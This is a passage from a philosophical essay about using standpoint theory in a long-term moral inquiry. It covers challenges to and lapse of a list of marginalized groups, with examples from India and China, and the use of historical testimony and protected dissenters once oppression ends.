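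Standing challenges are the best way to find hierarchies that no official has thought of, especially if outsiders can bring them. A family that can't afford care could point out how powerful the care workers' union has become, and a foreign researcher could point out a group that everyone in the country overlooks. But the Chinese petitions show that a right of challenge does little if the people who made the list also decide the result. India's experience suggests that most challengers will ask to join the list, so the inquiry could appoint someone to argue for removals. A panel chosen by lot could then hear both that person and the affected group.

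A combination seems best. Every entry would lapse after ten years unless the panel found that the arrangement described in it still existed, and signals and challenges could reopen an entry sooner. Even automatic lapse isn't foolproof. India's constitution originally reserved parliamentary seats for the Scheduled Castes for only ten years, but Parliament has extended the period every time it was about to end, most recently until 2030. The extensions may well have been justified, and the rule at least forced Parliament to vote on them publicly.

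The inquiry can also reduce resistance to removal by limiting what a group loses. India uses its lists to allocate jobs and university places, and around thirty people died in 2016 during protests by Jats seeking inclusion in the state of Haryana. A group that left the inquiry's list would lose only its priority in setting the first questions. Its earlier questions would stay on the agenda, and it could still file minority reports and challenge the list. Paying participants gives them more to lose, so the organizers should offer departing members help finding other work.

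The organizers also have to guard against removing groups too early. An official who wants to avoid questions about wages could announce that care workers are now powerful. Dropping a group too soon may lose questions that nobody else will ask, while keeping it too long mostly wastes time, which is a reason to require good evidence before removing a group. But if removal becomes too difficult, the list will keep growing and each group will get less time. With 100 hours of meetings, 20 groups would get five hours each, while 60 groups would get an hour and forty minutes. When the evidence is unclear, the panel could give a group a shorter hearing every few years and restore its full place if its new questions were good.

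### If oppression ends

In some descriptions of a long reflection, everyone is safe, free to move and free to join the debate, which leaves little room for oppression. If the reflection achieved this, or began with it, there would be no marginalized lives for inquiry to start from. Hundleby accepts this consequence for gender, writing that there would be no need for a specifically feminist standpoint theory if nobody suffered because of their gender.

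People who live as equals can still share a mistake. They might all believe that an endless life is a blessing, or that a mind running on a computer can't suffer, and there would be no oppressed group to disagree. In one respect, an equal society would be worse at finding its errors than an unequal one that listened to its critics. This is no reason to preserve oppression, which does far more harm than the criticism it prompts could repair, but an equal society would need other critics.

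The society should also be slow to conclude that oppression has ended. Slaveholders claimed that the people they enslaved were content, and a comfortable majority would find a similar belief convenient. The society might be right about its human members and wrong about animals or digital minds. Standing challenges should therefore remain open even if every entry on the list has lapsed.

Harding regards standpoint theory itself as a product of its time that will be "replaced by more useful epistemologies in the future", so it would be odd to write her method into a permanent constitution for moral inquiry. Her more lasting point is that people can recognize a community's shared assumptions by viewing them from another time, another place or another group in the same society. Ending oppression would remove many of the differences between groups, but an equal society could still look for critics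 in the past and among people who live differently.

#### Testimony from the past

Historical testimony is the easier substitute to arrange. People in an equal society could read what care workers, prisoners and enslaved people said about the institutions of their time, and ask whether any survive in a milder form. A reader who learned that employers once avoided paying daughters by praising their devotion might notice that her own society praises volunteers in much the same way.

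The dead can't answer new questions, and archives contain little from people who couldn't write or whose papers nobody kept. They also contain no direct criticism of assumptions that people adopted later. A care worker writing in 2026 could tell future readers a lot about dependence and exhaustion, but nothing about what it is like to have lived for 800 years.

A society can improve the archive while hierarchies are still changing. Hundleby notes that bringing disabled people into ordinary schools and workplaces gives them more opportunities and autonomy but can also remove sources of critical knowledge. Separate communities let people work out what they have in common, but these communities may dissolve when their members no longer need them. Inquirers could ask them to record their disagreements and unanswered questions before that happens, since their successes are more likely to be remembered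 anyway.

#### Protected dissent

Living critics have the advantage that they can reply. An inquiry could pay small groups to develop unpopular views for twenty years, protect their members from dismissal, and require the majority to answer them. Wu's simulations give this some support, since they suggest that a community learns better when some members don't settle on an answer too quickly. The groups would have to do some of their work apart from the majority, because people who hear the majority's arguments every day may give up their own views too soon.

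Someone whom an institution pays to disagree may have no personal reason to think anything is wrong. Care workers noticed that their backs hurt without being paid to look for problems. A professional critic might spend years on clever objections to harmless beliefs and miss an arrangement that causes real trouble.

Choosing critics whose lives differ would help. Milanovich observes that social locations don't have to involve oppression, and gives the example of people who work at night. Whether they live in Seattle or Kansas City, they sleep during the day and find few coffee shops open at midnight. Even a society of equals will have night workers, people in remote places, people with unusual bodies, and small communities that have chosen to live by other rules. Some common arrangements will suit these people badly, which will give them reason to question those arrangements, as Harding says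 of marginalized people.

Dissent in a society of equals is a weaker source of criticism than oppression has been, because fewer people will be badly off and most of them will be able to leave. Such a society should therefore use both historical testimony, which can partly make up for this weakness with evidence of severe harm, and living dissenters, who can examine new beliefs.

Someone would still have to decide when to replace Harding's method. Every few decades, the inquiry could test the method by repeating the comparison between panels that start from marginalized lives and panels drawn at random, with added panels of night workers, historians and paid dissenters. If the panels that started from marginalized lives no longer found more new and important questions than the random ones, and another kind of panel did, the inquiry should start from that panel's questions.
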